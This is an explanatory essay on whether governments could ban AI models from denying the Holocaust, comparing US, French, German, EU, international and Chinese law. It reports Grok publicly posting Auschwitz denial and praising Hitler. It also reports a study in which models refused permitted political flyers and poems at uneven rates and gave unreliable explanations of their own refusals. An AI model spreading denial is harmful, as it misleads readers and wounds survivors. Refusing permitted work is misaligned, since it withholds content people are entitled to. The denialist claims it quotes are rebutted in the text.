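# Government bans on what AI models may say: Holocaust denial and the compelling-interest test

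## What a ban on AI Holocaust denial would involve, and the test it would meet in America

Holocaust denial is the claim that the Nazi murder of the Jews did not happen, or a gross minimisation of it, for example by denying the gas chambers. At least 14 European Union countries, including France and Germany, make it a crime, according to *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). The United States does not, and American courts strike down most laws that punish an opinion, however false or hateful. These rules developed around human speakers, but AI models now answer questions about history too. In November 2025, the chatbot Grok posted that the Auschwitz crematoria were for disinfection, and French prosecutors have been examining its denial since then. Whether a government could forbid a model to produce such speech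 depends heavily on how legislators word the ban and which country's constitution applies.

### Denial and distortion

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) is a body of governments that works on Holocaust education and remembrance. In October 2013 its member countries agreed by consensus on a *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*. The definition has no legal force, though the UN General Assembly used it in a resolution of January 2022. It treats any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not take place as the core of denial. Denial may also include publicly denying or "calling into doubt" the main means of killing (gas chambers, mass shooting, starvation and torture) or the intent behind the genocide. It also includes accusing Jews of inventing or exaggerating the Holocaust for money or political advantage.

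The IHRA uses a separate term, distortion, for claims that excuse the perpetrators' allies, blame the Jews for their own genocide or present it as a good thing. The term also covers claims that shift responsibility for the camps from Germany to other nations, or grossly minimise the number of victims "in contradiction to reliable sources". A grossly understated death toll is therefore distortion under the IHRA's definition, but ordinary usage and some criminal laws group it with denial.

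The definition is inconsistent about intent. One kind of distortion covers only "intentional efforts" to excuse or minimise, but the wording on victim numbers does not mention intent. The European Jewish Congress' *What is Holocaust distortion and why is it a problem* reproduces IHRA guidance that distortion can be unintentional and still feed antisemitism. Teachers and campaigners can work with a definition this loose, but it is awkward to apply to an AI model, because a model's intent is hard to establish and models make mistakes.

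### Where a model's answers can change, and whom a law can bind

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called "weights", that capture statistical patterns in its training text. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, divides a working AI system into four parts: the user's request, the weights, the algorithms that use them, and the output, which may be text, an image or sound. The algorithms turn the request into numbers, calculate likely continuations and pick among them, often with a little deliberate randomness.

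The developer, the company that trains the model and decides how it should behave, first shapes the model's answers by choosing the training data. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC. A developer could likewise leave out denial literature. After the initial training, developers refine the model with a set of techniques called "post-training". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in ability increasingly come from this stage. Developers also use post-training to limit the model's behaviour, and some publish the rules they want it to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for instance, sets out which instructions the model should prioritise when they conflict.

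Unlike training, standing instructions and filters act on each conversation without changing the model's weights. Standing instructions, or "system messages", are text that a company attaches to every exchange, usually out of the user's sight. A company can rewrite them in minutes, which also makes them easy to misuse. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use them to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Filters check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, sometimes against a list of forbidden keywords. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, its developer, xAI, said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on the social network X, which amounts to a filter on answers. Software can also rewrite requests before they reach the model. Google appears to have done this with Gemini by adding diversity terms to users'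 prompts.

Companies stack these controls because any one of them can fail, a practice the industry calls "defence-in-depth" (*International AI Safety Report*, second key update, 2025). Small changes in a request can still produce very different results. In April 2023 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked ChatGPT to write, "for fun", a false advertisement saying that aspirin prevents cancer, and it did. It refused a request for an advertisement "falsely claiming" that chocolate brownies prevent cancer (Sunstein, *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, 2024). Today's models are far better, but a law against AI denial still has to deal with the fact that a model, unlike a printed book, has no fixed text. It produces a given sentence with some probability, in answer to some requests and not others.

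A ban must also specify whom it binds. Slides that Coleman (2026) presented to Kentucky legislators distinguish developers, deployers and users, and show whose rights each kind of rule concerns. A rule on output concerns the rights of all three, while a duty to label AI content concerns only those of developers and deployers. A deployer, or operator, offers the model to the public inside a product, such as a history tutor for schools. Often the developer and the operator are the same company. A duty on developers can cover training. Operators who license someone else's model mostly control only its instructions and filters, so a duty on them covers little else. A duty on users would cover what they ask for and what they then publish. Sunstein argues that if someone asks a chatbot for a libel against a neighbour and posts the result, courts should treat that person like anyone else who spreads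 another's libel.

### The First Amendment and strict scrutiny

The First Amendment to the US Constitution (1791) bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) extends the rule to the states. Neither binds private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two film-makers complained that the nonprofit running Manhattan's public-access cable channels had suspended them over a film criticising it. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim because the nonprofit was a private body and could exercise its own editorial judgement, even though the city had chosen it and the state regulated it heavily.

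A developer may forbid Holocaust denial on its own service without raising any First Amendment question. Storyboard18's *France steps up action against Elon Musk's Grok after Holocaust denial claims* reports that the Auschwitz Memorial complained that Grok's answer broke X's own policies, which suggests the memorial thought X already had such a rule. The constitutional problem arises when a legislature orders a company to filter out Holocaust denial.

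American courts first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. The U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that such laws are presumptively unconstitutional and normally face strict scrutiny. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and eight of the nine justices held that the lower courts had tested the law too leniently as applied to a counsellor who only talks to clients. Viewpoint discrimination, where the state forbids one side of a question and permits the other, is worse still, and governments must nearly always abstain from it. The usual rule does not cover a few old and narrow categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and "fighting words". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification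 Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that laws not based on content tend to face intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that governments pass far more often.

Strict scrutiny has two parts, and the government carries the burden of proof on both.

The government must show a compelling interest, which means a public aim of the highest importance, tied to a problem it can show is real. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), a case about California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, the U.S. Supreme Court required the state to identify an actual problem and would not simply defer to the legislature's reading of competing psychological studies.

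The government must also show that the rule is narrowly tailored, meaning that it addresses the harm without restricting speech needlessly. Courts ask whether the rule covers speech that does no comparable harm. They also ask whether it leaves equally harmful speech alone, since that casts doubt on the stated aim. The government loses if a less restrictive means, one that burdens less speech, would work as well.

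Very few laws survive strict scrutiny. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a case about age checks on pornographic websites, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) counted only one speech law that it had held to trigger and satisfy the test. This was the federal ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations, which the justices upheld in 2010 while giving the executive unusual deference on national security. A footnote explains why the count leaves out a 2015 case about a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign donations. Five justices thought that ban could survive strict scrutiny or needed to pass only a gentler test, but only four of them thought strict scrutiny applied. The Court called the test "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances". Its count covers only its own decisions, so it doesn't show how often lower courts have upheld laws under the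 test.

### A model statute and five outputs

An invented law makes the problem easier to handle:

> "No one may offer the public an AI system that denies or grossly minimises the Holocaust."

The model statute applies to whoever offers the system. This covers operators and developers who run their own service, but not users. A company could choose to comply through its data, post-training, instructions or filters. The statute does not require intent, make an exception for fiction or teaching, or settle whether one bad answer in a million breaks the law. A real legislature would probably address some of these gaps.

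Consider five things that a model might produce:

- (a) Answering an open question about Auschwitz, the model volunteers that the gas chambers were for disinfection.
- (b) At a novelist's request, it writes a speech for a character who is a Holocaust denier.
- (c) It summarises deniers' arguments for a teacher, with a rebuttal to each.
- (d) It gives a wrong death toll by mistake, say 100,000 for Auschwitz.
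- (e) It takes a side in a real dispute among historians.

Output (a) is Holocaust denial by any definition, and it is false. The Nazis used the pesticide Zyklon B at Auschwitz both to delouse clothing and to murder people in gas chambers. A spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the SS's complete inventory of the camp's disinfection rooms, dated 30 July 1943, does not include the gas chambers.

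The novelist's speech in (b) might contain the same sentences as (a). So might the teacher's summary in (c), which has to state a denier's argument before answering it. These outputs differ from (a) in their purpose and context, neither of which appears in the model statute.

Output (d) is an error of arithmetic or memory. More than a million people died at Auschwitz-Birkenau, most of them Jews, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Whatever caused the error, a figure of 100,000 grossly minimises the killing and contradicts reliable sources.

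An example for (e) is the long argument over whether Hitler had settled on extermination well before the war or whether Nazi policy escalated by steps until 1941. Historians who favour the second account do not doubt that the killing was deliberate. But the IHRA lists doubt about the "intentionality" of the genocide as a form of denial, so a crude filter or a careless prosecutor could mistake their view for denial.

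A court could look at these outputs one at a time or all together. The counsellor in *Chiles v. Salazar* challenged Colorado's law only as it applied to her own conversations. Getting a whole statute struck down is harder, because under the rule the justices quoted in *Paxton*, its unconstitutional applications must be "substantially disproportionate" to the lawful ones. A state might therefore lose over the novelist and the teacher but still enforce its statute against (a), provided it may punish (a) at all.

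### The argument against the statute

The case that an American court would strike down the model statute runs like this:

1. The First Amendment covers what an AI model writes.
2. Holocaust denial does not fall within any unprotected category of speech.
3. The model statute is a content-based rule.
4. The state must therefore prove that the statute serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.
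5. A state usually cannot prove both.

The steps are familiar from general writing on AI and free speech. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, applies them to chatbots in nearly this order. He starts from the view that many outputs are protected speech, sets aside defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity, and concludes that laws aimed at a chatbot's message will face a test they rarely pass. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, applies the same reasoning to pending bills and finds that most of them "trigger and fail strict scrutiny", leaving narrow room for the states. Lyons was writing for the American Enterprise Institute and Barthold works for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, but neither was writing about Holocaust denial.

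A defender of the statute needs to refute only one premise. If the First Amendment does not cover AI output, a state could ban (a) through (e) and no speech test would apply. If denial belongs to an unprotected category, the state could also punish human deniers, which may go much further than the statute's sponsors want. If the rule is not based on content, the milder test applies. Under current doctrine, premise 4 follows from the first three. Premise 5 is a forecast from past cases, and a state with better evidence or a narrower statute could prove it wrong.

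Sunstein comes closest to discussing a ban on AI Holocaust denial. He describes draft Chinese rules from April 2023 that would have stopped AI companies from offering prohibited accounts of history, and says that nothing like them seems imaginable in the United States, Canada or Europe. This overstates the contrast with Europe, because France and Germany have long made Holocaust denial a crime, though the Chinese draft went much further and also covered criticism of the country's leaders.

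## How France, Germany and China restrict what AI models say

France and Germany wrote their Holocaust denial laws with pamphleteers and politicians in mind, so prosecutors there now have to apply offences designed for human authors to chatbots. Chinese regulators wrote rules specifically for AI models, and they check how a model answers before the public may use it.

### What the Gayssot Act punishes

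In July 1990 the French parliament passed a law against racism proposed by the Communist deputy Jean-Claude Gayssot. It added Article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. The article makes it a crime to publicly contest the Nazi crimes against humanity, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

Prosecutors do not have to prove the Holocaust in each trial. Article 24 bis refers to crimes against humanity as the 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defined them. The perpetrators must have belonged to an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, such as the SS, or a French or international court must have convicted them. The prosecution must then show that the defendant publicly contested such a crime, through means such as speeches at meetings, printed texts or electronic communication to the public.

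The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, interprets "contest" in Article 24 bis to include insinuation and feigned doubt. In 1997 it held that disputing the number of victims at a particular camp is not in itself an offence, but that grossly understating the number in bad faith is. The Constitutional Council upheld the article in January 2016, partly because it allows historical debate.

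This makes the French offence narrower than the model statute. The wrong death toll in output (d) would be an offence only if someone acted in bad faith. The historians' dispute in (e) falls outside the law because neither side contests the crime. The teacher's summary in (c) includes an answer to each of the deniers' claims, so a court would have trouble finding that it contests the crime.

Article 24 bis covers only public statements, so it probably does not apply to a chatbot's reply in a private window until somebody publishes it. The novelist in (b) could therefore draft the denier's speech in private, though the article might apply once the novel is published. The model statute, by contrast, applies to any system offered to the public, even if each conversation is private.

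### Grok's posts about Auschwitz

Grok, unlike most chatbots, has an account on X that answers users in public. In November 2025 a user asked it to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). On 17 November Grok replied in French, claiming that the plans of the crematoria showed rooms designed for disinfection against typhus, with ventilation suited to that purpose. It also repeated an old denialist argument that the cyanide residues were too small for repeated gassings, a claim reproduced in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a joint statement by the human rights league LDH and the anti-racist group SOS Racisme. heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* reports that the chatbot also called the mass murder a "narrative".

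The post had drawn a million views and was still up at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday, The Times of Israel reported. It was deleted after about three days, according to The Jewish Chronicle. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reports that Grok later posted a correction acknowledging the murders in the gas chambers. By that Friday, Grok's answers about Auschwitz seemed accurate again.

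Several ministers, including Industry Minister Roland Lescure, reported Grok's posts to the Paris prosecutor under a rule that requires public officials to flag possible crimes. They called the posts "manifestly illicit", according to Adamson (2025) in *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*. They thought the content could amount to racially motivated defamation as well as Holocaust denial. Some of the posts listed Jewish public figures. The government also alerted the national police platform for illegal online content and France's digital regulator, Arcom. LDH and SOS Racisme filed a criminal complaint and announced reports to both bodies.

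### The Paris investigation

Prosecutors added Grok's posts to an existing investigation of X. Accounts differ on when that investigation began. The Times of Israel dates it to July 2025. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, gives January in the introduction but lists a formal opening in July.

The Paris public prosecutor's office opened its investigation into X in January 2025, after receiving two reports on the 12th of that month, as it explained in a press release of 3 February 2026 (Parquet de Paris, 2026). One report came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, who suspected that someone had manipulated X's algorithm. Kyiv Post carried the prosecutors' announcement of an investigation soon after his report, which is consistent with the January date. Many readers thought the investigation began in July 2025 because the office announced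 on 11 July that it had entrusted the inquiry to the gendarmerie two days earlier (Parquet de Paris, 2025).

The case widened again after Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the new year. On 3 February 2026 cybercrime prosecutors and gendarmes searched X's Paris offices, with Europol present. They invited Elon Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. According to Hendrix, X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless". X had earlier accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech.

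French investigators may also have trouble getting evidence from the United States. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the US Justice Department told them it would not assist the investigation. A French court can order X to act in France, but the company's engineers and most of its records are elsewhere.

On 6 May 2026 prosecutors moved the case to a judicial investigation, led by independent investigating judges. The next day the Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine suspected offences. Most concern sexual images and personal data, but the last is contesting a crime against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". Prosecutors asked the judges to place X Corp, xAI, its parent company X.AI Holdings, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. This status requires serious or consistent evidence, but is not a conviction and does not guarantee a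 trial. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

The judges do not appear to have granted the request yet. In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). So no court has decided whether a chatbot's post can be criminal Holocaust denial.

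### Who commits the crime when a machine writes the words

A chatbot cannot be a defendant in France, so prosecutors have to find a person or company behind what it posts. Under French press law, if someone recorded an electronic message before it went out, the principal offender is the director of publication, the person legally in charge of the service. Otherwise it is the author or, if there is no author to prosecute, the "producer", a term French courts have applied to people who create and run online forums.

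Grok's software completes each reply before posting it, but nobody reviews the reply first. A court could treat completing the reply as fixing the message in advance, which would make the director of publication responsible. It could also decide that the reply has no human author and hold the producer responsible. The case for holding the user responsible is weak if his request was neutral, but much stronger if he worded it to get a denialist post.

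Since 2004, French law has also exempted companies from criminal liability for press offences to which this order of responsibility applies. The prosecutors' request names three companies and two people without specifying which offences apply to each, so the companies might face the data and image charges while only Musk and Yaccarino face the denial charge. The February summons described the two as X's managers "de facto and de jure" at the time of the events. But Yaccarino had left in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post, which makes her a doubtful defendant on the denial charge.

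French law also requires intent for a crime of this grade. In ordinary denial cases, judges infer intent from the words, because someone who writes that the gas chambers were for delousing usually means it. That inference fails when a statistical process produces the words and nobody at the company wanted it to. Prosecutors might try to show that someone set Grok up to give such answers, or that managers knew about the post and left it online. The three days before deletion could matter for the second theory, but only if investigators can show who knew about the post during that time.

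Complicity is another possible basis. Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes the allegation as complicity in denial by Grok. That wording is legally awkward because complicity requires someone else to have committed the principal offence, and the accomplice must have knowingly helped. An executive who was merely careless about testing would not be an accomplice. In February, investigators sought evidence relevant to these questions. According to the law firm DDG, it included material on Grok, data on X's moderation systems and internal documents about who made decisions.

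European law protects hosts from liability for users' content as long as they do not know about it. X may claim this protection, but it applies poorly to Grok's posts because they come from software that X's own corporate group runs. Godard (2026), in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, relays unconfirmed reports that French magistrates want to go further and treat X as co-author of its users' offences. They would not need to do so for the Auschwitz post, because no user wrote it.

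### Germany: false facts, Nazi opinions and Google's own words

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, on incitement of the people, has expressly covered Holocaust denial since 1994. Its third paragraph sets a maximum of five years in prison for publicly approving of, denying or downplaying the Nazi genocide in a manner likely to disturb the public peace. The offence requires intent, which includes accepting the result as a real possibility. Acts that serve art, scholarship, teaching, civic education or reporting on history are exempt, which would protect the teacher in (c) and probably the novelist in (b). German criminal law punishes only individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge a person at the company rather than the company itself.

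Germany's Constitutional Court has defended these bans on two different grounds, which people often confuse. In 1994 it considered an order requiring a far-right party to prevent Holocaust denial at a meeting with David Irving, the British denier. The judges held that denial is a demonstrably false statement of fact, which freedom of opinion does not protect. They had little need to weigh the speaker's freedom against other interests, because a known falsehood contributes nothing to the opinions that the constitution protects.

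The *Wunsiedel* decision of November 2009 concerned opinions. Officials had banned a march in the Bavarian town of Wunsiedel in memory of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, under the fourth paragraph of section 130. That paragraph punishes people who disturb the public peace by approving of, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule in a way that violates the dignity of its victims. The German constitution lets the state limit opinions only through "general laws", which do not single out a particular opinion. The judges conceded that this paragraph does single one out, but upheld it as an exception justified by Germany's history, since the country built its post-war constitutional order as a rejection of Nazi rule.

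An American court would call such a law viewpoint discrimination and would almost certainly strike it down. But the German judges kept the exception narrow. They said the state may not suppress even Nazi ideas merely because they are repugnant or might poison people's minds, and must point to a threat to peaceful coexistence. In 2018 the same court applied this reasoning to section 130(3). It let the conviction of Ursula Haverbeck, a persistent denier, stand, but overturned a man's conviction for downplaying the genocide because the lower courts had not shown a danger to the public peace. The model statute treats denial and gross minimisation alike, so even in Germany its ban on minimisation would need more justification than its ban on denial.

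None of these cases involved AI. The closest German ruling on AI output comes from a civil dispute about business reputation. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently because the system confused them with other companies. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction in 2026, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports. The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because the AI had rewritten the search results in its own structure and drawn connections found in none of the linked sources. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court did not think they should have to.

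The ruling makes it easier to hold a company responsible for a chatbot's Holocaust denial, because companies can no longer argue that the machine only passes on what others wrote. The court also gave little weight to the free speech defence. It reasoned that an AI's opinion results from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction, so offering AI research is mainly a business activity and at most a secondary exercise of free expression.

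That reasoning would not apply easily to section 130. A court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding intent, but a criminal court has to find it, and intent is harder to prove when a statement expresses nobody's belief. The Munich ruling is also a provisional decision by a lower court, and Google has announced an appeal.

### What EU law adds

The European Union has no rule that forbids AI models to deny the Holocaust. Its 2008 framework decision on racism requires member states to criminalise denial and gross trivialisation of the Nazi genocide, but only when it is public and likely to incite violence or hatred. States may narrow the offence further to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. France goes beyond this minimum because Article 24 bis does not require proof of likely incitement.

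The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so a post denying the Holocaust can be illegal in France and lawful in a country without a denial offence. Platforms must offer a way to report illegal content and must act on valid reports to keep their protection from liability as hosts. Very large platforms, including X, must also assess and reduce the systemic risks from their design and algorithms, including the spread of illegal content. The European Commission can fine a company up to six per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

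This duty may be more useful than criminal law for regulating AI chatbots, because regulators can ask whether X tested Grok properly without proving that anyone intended a particular post. In November 2025 the Commission called some of Grok's output "appalling" and said it was in contact with X. It opened an investigation in January 2026, but that concerned Grok's sexualised images. In December 2025 the Commission had fined X €120 million over the design of its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its limits on researchers' access to data. Noude incorrectly describes that fine as a penalty for hateful content.

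The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to model developers as well. They must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, which can include serious harm to fundamental rights. The Act does not prescribe what a model should say about Auschwitz. A regulator could perhaps argue that a model prone to antisemitic falsehoods poses a systemic risk, but a single false reply would hardly qualify.

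### Why proportionality can uphold a denial ban

French and German laws must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, which 46 countries have joined. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, including the right to receive information, but lets states restrict it. A restriction must have a clear basis in law and pursue one of several listed aims, such as preventing disorder or protecting other people's rights. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which the European Court of Human Rights says requires a pressing social need and a burden on the speaker that is proportionate to the aim. The Court leaves national authorities some room for judgement on both points, and it looks closely at the severity of the penalty.

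At first the Court could decide Holocaust denial cases largely without this test. The applicant in *Garaudy v. France* (2003) was a philosopher whom French courts had convicted under the Gayssot Act for a book that disputed the genocide. The judges ruled most of his complaint inadmissible under Article 17 of the Convention, which stops people from using their rights to destroy the rights of others. They did not regard denying a clearly established event such as the Holocaust as historical research.

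*Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) shows that this treatment does not extend to every denial of genocide. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had told Swiss audiences that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie", and a Swiss court convicted him. The European Court held, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction violated Article 10. The majority reasoned that he had not called for hatred, that the events had happened some 90 years earlier and had no direct link with Switzerland, and that a criminal conviction was a serious interference with his freedom of expression.

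The majority also explained why the Holocaust differs. The main justification for punishing its denial is that in countries such as Germany, France, Austria and Belgium, denial always carries an antisemitic and antidemocratic message, even when its author presents it as research. That the Holocaust is well established matters less, since the same is true of much else in history. The justification depends on place and history, so it does little to justify bans on other falsehoods.

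The Court applied this in *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019). Udo Pastörs, a far-right member of a regional parliament, had spoken there of "the so-called Holocaust" the day after Holocaust Remembrance Day. German courts gave him an eight-month suspended sentence for defamation and violating the memory of the dead, not for an offence under section 130. This time the European Court weighed the case under Article 10 instead of dismissing it under Article 17 alone. It found that he had deliberately stated untruths to defame Jews, that Germany had a special responsibility because of its past and that the penalty was proportionate.

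A European government can therefore win a case that an American government would probably lose. European courts don't start with a presumption against the government, and they count the country's history in its favour. They don't require it to prove that every milder measure would fail, or that bans make denial less common, which is a separate and difficult empirical question.

AI-written denial would still be a new kind of case. The Court's reasoning in *Perinçek* relies on what denial reveals about a speaker's ideology, and its reasoning in *Pastörs* relies on deliberate lying. Neither rationale fits a model that produces a denialist sentence because of its training data. A government might argue instead that such a sentence affects survivors and readers the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. That argument seems reasonable for output (a), particularly if the penalty is a fine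 on a company rather than prison for an executive. It is much weaker when applied to the novelist and the teacher, who have Article 10 rights of their own.

### AI output under international law

Aswad's argument in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, an article in the Journal of Free Speech Law, centers on users' rights. American scholars have argued at length about whether AI output is anybody's speech. Aswad thinks the global standard on free expression makes much of that dispute unnecessary, because it protects each person's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI output. People also have a right to share a model's output as part of their own speech. A government that restricts AI output must therefore justify the restriction, even if the model and its developer have no rights. Aswad adds that companies offering general-purpose AI should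 respect free expression too.

The main source of this standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Like the European Convention, it allows restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary for certain aims. It is unsettled whether a ban on Holocaust denial qualifies. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, accepted a French academic's conviction under the Gayssot Act for denying the gas chambers, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. But the Committee was uneasy about how broadly the Act might apply in other cases. In 2011 it declared in *General Comment No. 34* that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty.

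Aswad's approach therefore determines who can complain about a ban on AI denial, but not whether the complaint should succeed. A state could try to reconcile the two UN positions by punishing denial only where it stirs up hatred, but the model statute has no such limit.

### China's rules, from forbidden content to filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, but not models that companies develop or use only internally. The final version is milder than the April 2023 draft that Sunstein discussed, and directs regulators to encourage innovation as well as security.

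The Measures first list what a service may not generate, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The list also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. Services must also uphold "core socialist values". The list doesn't name Holocaust denial, though officials could treat it as ethnic hatred. Chinese authorities worry most about claims concerning China's own history. Since 2021, for instance, people have risked up to three years in prison for slandering the country's heroes and martyrs.

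The Measures also resolve the question that troubles French prosecutors by giving the service provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content. Officials therefore do not need to find an author or prove intent.

A company then has to check its training data, as detailed in *TC260-003*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Under this document, the company samples each source before collecting from it and rejects the source if more than five per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. After assembling the data, it has people inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. The document sorts the risks into 31 kinds, including those concerning political values, discrimination and privacy. A national standard with a similar structure to *TC260-003*, *GB/T 45654-2025*, took effect in November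 2025.

Before launch, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also prepares 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and at most five per cent of a sample from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so the company has to teach the model acceptable answers and cannot pass by making it refuse every sensitive question.

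Unlike the model statute, the Chinese document allows for a model's unpredictability by accepting a certain failure rate before launch. The Measures are stricter once a service is running. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this works much like a licence, because officials review the company's test results and test the model themselves before the service opens to the public. Many smaller services build on a model that has already passed and go through a simpler registration.

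European denial laws punish particular statements after publication, and a defendant can contest each one before a judge. In China, most of the restriction happens inside the company, months before any user asks a question, so there are few individual decisions to challenge. China's approach is also much better suited to controlling AI models. A legislature that wanted near-certain compliance with the model statute might end up copying parts of it.

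### Whether restrictions reach users in other countries

Many companies sell the same model worldwide, so one country's speech rules might shape answers elsewhere. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested this with criticism of governments. Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions, and one of the models the Board tested was Meta's.

In March 2026 the researchers gave seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three asked for opinions, and two involved violence. Each request concerned one of four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, in one of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the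 United States do not. The researchers sent each version of each request five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, and got 13,524 usable answers out of a possible 14,000. Software sorted these into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers 97 per cent of the time on a separate sample.

The models refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

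| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

When asked for opinions, however, the models refused 41 per cent of the time for both groups. When they did give an opinion, they were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, often because of the danger to protesters. They were also less likely to recommend supporting those governments, so their answers did not simply reflect official propaganda.

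The results do not establish that Thai or Chinese law governs what an Australian can get from an American chatbot. Gemini 3 Pro did cite Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused to write a flyer, but the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Some models also cited rules against criticising named leaders that they did not apply to Donald Trump or King Charles III. Chinese regulation is an unlikely general cause, because the widest gap in the table belongs to an American model rather than to either of DeepSeek's. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, mostly because of Anthropic's models, even though it does not enforce laws against political criticism. Developers may have trained their models to be wary of dangerous or disputed subjects, which would produce much the same pattern without any government's involvement.

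Ten hand-picked places are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Some of the models were old when the Board tested them, and the researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so users of finished products may see different answers. The study did not test Holocaust denial, and a model's refusal to criticise a king is weak evidence of how it would treat a false claim about Auschwitz.

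The study does show that developers have a choice, since three of the models in the table treated the two groups of countries almost identically. A company that had to obey a French ban on Holocaust denial by AI could filter answers for users in France without changing the model, as social networks block some posts only in the countries where they are illegal. If it changed the training instead, the model might refuse to write a Holocaust denier's speech for an American novelist because of a law that the United States could not pass.

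## Whether the First Amendment covers what an AI model writes

An American court must decide whether the First Amendment applies to what a speech law regulates before it tests the law. Lawyers call this the question of coverage, and the first premise of the argument against the model statute depends on the answer.

Few people claim that a model has free speech rights of its own. Sunstein compares a model to a toaster. The only ruling on animals he could find, from 1983, denied First Amendment rights to Blackie the Talking Cat. In 2016, law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton suggested that existing law does not rule out rights for sufficiently complex machines. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), replies that even most human speakers have no First Amendment rights, because they are foreigners abroad.

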